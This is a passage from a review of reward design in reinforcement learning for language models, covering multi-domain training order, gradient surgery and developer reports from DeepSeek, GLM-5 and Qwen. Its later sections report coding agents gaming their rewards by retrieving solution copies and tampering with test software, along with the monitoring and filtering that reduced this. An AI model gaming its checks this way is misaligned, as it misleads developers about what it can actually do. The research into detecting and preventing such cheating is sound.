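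On nine benchmarks, the specialists averaged 60.2% in their own domains and the mixed model 61.2%. The mixed model was ahead in maths, instruction following and tool use, and about 2 points behind in code. It trained for a total of 1,000 steps across five domains, while each specialist trained for 400 steps in its own domain. The mixed model's average lead was 4.15 points over specialists trained for 200 steps each, which together used a similar amount of computing.

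In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths with a verifier and on chat with the same Skywork model that Yin and colleagues used. A policy trained on maths and then chat scored 9.6 points lower in conversation than a chat-only policy. A policy trained in the opposite order scored only 1.3 points lower in maths than a maths-only policy, but the maths stage sharply reduced its skill at chat. Mixing the maths and chat prompts did not solve the problem, as even a policy trained on 90% maths prompts did not match the maths-only one.

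Cai and colleagues attribute the effect of training order to entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are. Maths training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it. A policy with low entropy explores fewer kinds of answer in the next stage, so training on maths first limits how much it can later learn about conversation. They also found that in mixed training, the gradients for maths and chat often pointed in opposing directions.

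Their remedy builds on an older method called gradient surgery. When the dot product of two domains' gradients is negative, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other:

new g(maths) = g(maths) − [ g(maths)·g(chat) / |g(chat)|² ] × g(chat)

and the same with the two domains exchanged. Suppose a network has only two weights, with a maths gradient of (1, 0) and a chat gradient of (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), and a step based on it does nothing for maths. The dot product is −1 and the squared length of the chat gradient is 2, so the maths gradient becomes (1, 0) + ½ × (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). By the same rule, the chat gradient becomes (0, 1). The new sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves maths and improves chat as much as before.

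Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each component of the network, because two domains may conflict in one component and agree in another. Across maths, chat and instruction following, their method beat ordinary mixed training by an average of 4.3 points with a Llama model and 4.5 with a Qwen model. Both methods used the same rewards, so this much of the loss from mixed training could be recovered without better rewards.

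Yang and colleagues removed reward models from the question altogether by using only problems with known answers.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

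Training on the same three sets of problems gave an average score of 69.3% in one order and 56.3% in the opposite order. Much of the harm to science came from training on maths. The model scored 38.3% on GPQA after training on science, but further training on maths reduced this to 25.4%, about what guessing would get on four-option questions. With maths first and science second, it scored 40.8%. Some of this loss may again be due to format, since the untrained model scored only about 10% on GPQA, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

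A loss of this kind can be easy to reverse. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* trained a policy on code, maths, general question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its maths score fell from 66.5% after the maths stage to 57.7% at the end, while code and question answering held steady. A short extra round of maths training raised the maths score to 66.0% and lowered the creative writing score by only about half a point. Even without further training, undoing the question-answering stage's changes in a selected 9.8% of the network recovered 57% of the maths accuracy lost in that stage. The policy had evidently kept most of the underlying skill. These were single training runs, but the fall and the recovery are both large.

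Several differences between the experiments could explain why they disagree. The model in *To Mix or To Merge* had been trained on every domain before reinforcement learning began, while Yang and colleagues started from the untuned base model. Cai and colleagues combined maths with chat, which seem to require conflicting changes to the policy. That pairing can't fully explain the disagreement, because Yin and colleagues found no clear interference between maths and chat in their mixed runs. A developer therefore can't tell from a weak score in one domain what caused it. Before replacing the reward, they could try a short extra round of training in that domain, which would take little compute.

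### What developers report using

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3 itself to judge answers to open-ended questions. The model scored 87.0% on RewardBench with one judgement and 89.6% with a majority vote of six.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the model became good at reasoning, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. Neither reward covered readability. DeepSeek then developed DeepSeek-R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on examples.

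The 2026 report *DeepSeek-V4* divides tasks by how easily they can be checked. Rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek has replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that judges answers against rubrics. The same network serves as policy and judge, and is trained in both roles together. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but gives no measurements alongside the description. A policy that judges its own answers may reward its own mistakes.

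Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University kept more kinds of reward for their model. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a first stage of reinforcement learning on maths, science, code and reasoning with tools, mixed in roughly equal shares. Each domain, and each source of problems within it, has its own judge model or checking system, which marks an answer right or wrong. The developers observed stable and significant gains in all four domains. A later stage covers writing, role-play, translation and other general tasks, and there they combine three kinds of reward:

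- Rules are precise, but cover only what a rule can express.
- Scalar reward models give steady scores and train efficiently, but the policy can exploit superficial patterns in them.
- Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

The developers present these as general properties, but the evidence in earlier sections only partly supports this, because simple tricks fooled some generative judges more easily than scalar verifiers. The GLM-5 team also uses answers written by human experts as style examples for the policy, because training only on model-written answers tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose.

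Both companies finish by distilling several teachers into one model, using much the same token-by-token signal as RM-OPD uses for judges. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialists, each with rewards suited to its domain, and combines them this way instead of training one policy on everything. The GLM-5 team trains one model in stages and uses its earlier versions as teachers to recover skills that later stages weakened. A post by Yumo Xu lists two more developer reports from early 2026, on MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron-Cascade 2, that describe distilling from several teachers.

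DeepSeek says it chose distillation because it largely avoids the performance losses common in mixed reinforcement learning. In *To Mix or To Merge*, distilling the five specialists gave an average of 61.6%, only slightly better than the 61.2% from mixed training, which needed 58% of the GPU time. That experiment used a small model and no learned rewards, so the advantage might be larger in DeepSeek's setting.

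These reports show that separate rewards work at large scale, but not that they are necessary, because neither developer describes training the same model with one general reward for comparison.

### Four rewards within one domain

Even a single domain may need more than one reward. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes four for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software over many steps:

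| Task | Source of reward |
|---|---|
| Fixing a fault in existing software | The project's tests |
| Building a web page or other interface | A judge with a rubric, which can also operate the page in a browser |
| Helping real users | Signals in the users' replies and behaviour |
| Long projects with a loose specification | An agent that inspects the finished code over several rounds |

The team assesses each reward on whether it is cheap enough to use at scale, how much of the user's real intention it captures, and whether it withstands a policy trained to maximise it. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but capture little of the intention. Language-model judges are cheap and capture more, but a strong policy can exploit them. Human experts capture the intention well and are hard to exploit, but they are too slow and expensive for training.

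The best-studied rewards are based on software tests. The tasks come from real changes to public software projects, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its version passes the project's tests and 0 if it doesn't. Some of these tasks are unfair. An instruction may refer to a private Slack discussion, or a test may require the agent to reproduce a typo from the original code. A reward based on such a test can't train the agent to solve the task properly.

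The team therefore has a language-model agent explore each project and decide whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The second judgement is harder. The agent's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 75.0 on human-labelled tasks, 78.7 when it also saw worked examples and 81.2 when it was also given the correct fix. A reference answer helps in judging tasks, as it does in judging answers. Tasks that the policy never solved were more often faulty than those it usually solved, so a low success rate can reflect bad rewards as well as hard problems. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two software benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

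Even good tests leave room for cheating because they check only the final code. The team reviewed the actions of one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, which passed the tests in 60.0% of its attempts. In the 4.3% of attempts where it retrieved a copy of the solution, it passed 72.3% of the time. Where it tampered with the testing software, it passed only 41.5% of the time. An agent may tamper mainly when it is stuck, so the lower rate doesn't show that tampering reduces its chance of passing.

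The team blocked the obvious ways to find the solution by removing later versions of the code from the project's history and cutting off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. They then monitored the agent's actions. With the task filter and the monitoring in place, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three benchmarks, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of the same tasks, the total solved fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the better reward made the model worse.

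The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* reports benefits from the other three rewards. A judge that operated a web page was harder to fool with long code than one that only read the source. Learning from users' feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. For long projects, training data selected by the inspecting agent worked better than a random sample of the same size.

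The Qwen team argues from this experience that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves. Every reward only approximates what the user wants, and a more capable policy finds more ways to exploit the difference. Developers would have to keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

Other experiments support parts of this argument. Judges catch fewer of the mistakes made by stronger models, and retraining a reward model during policy training preserved far more of the real reward than leaving it fixed. But the evidence doesn't show that every fixed reward must eventually fail. The team cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as intended. The theorem doesn't imply that the checks for a particular task must fail, or that they fail more often as policies improve.

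The argument is most convincing for tasks whose goal nobody can fully specify, such as designing a pleasant web page or advising the family in the driving example. Even a very capable policy has much less to exploit when a verifier compares a final number with a known answer, as long as the policy can't access that answer or alter the check.
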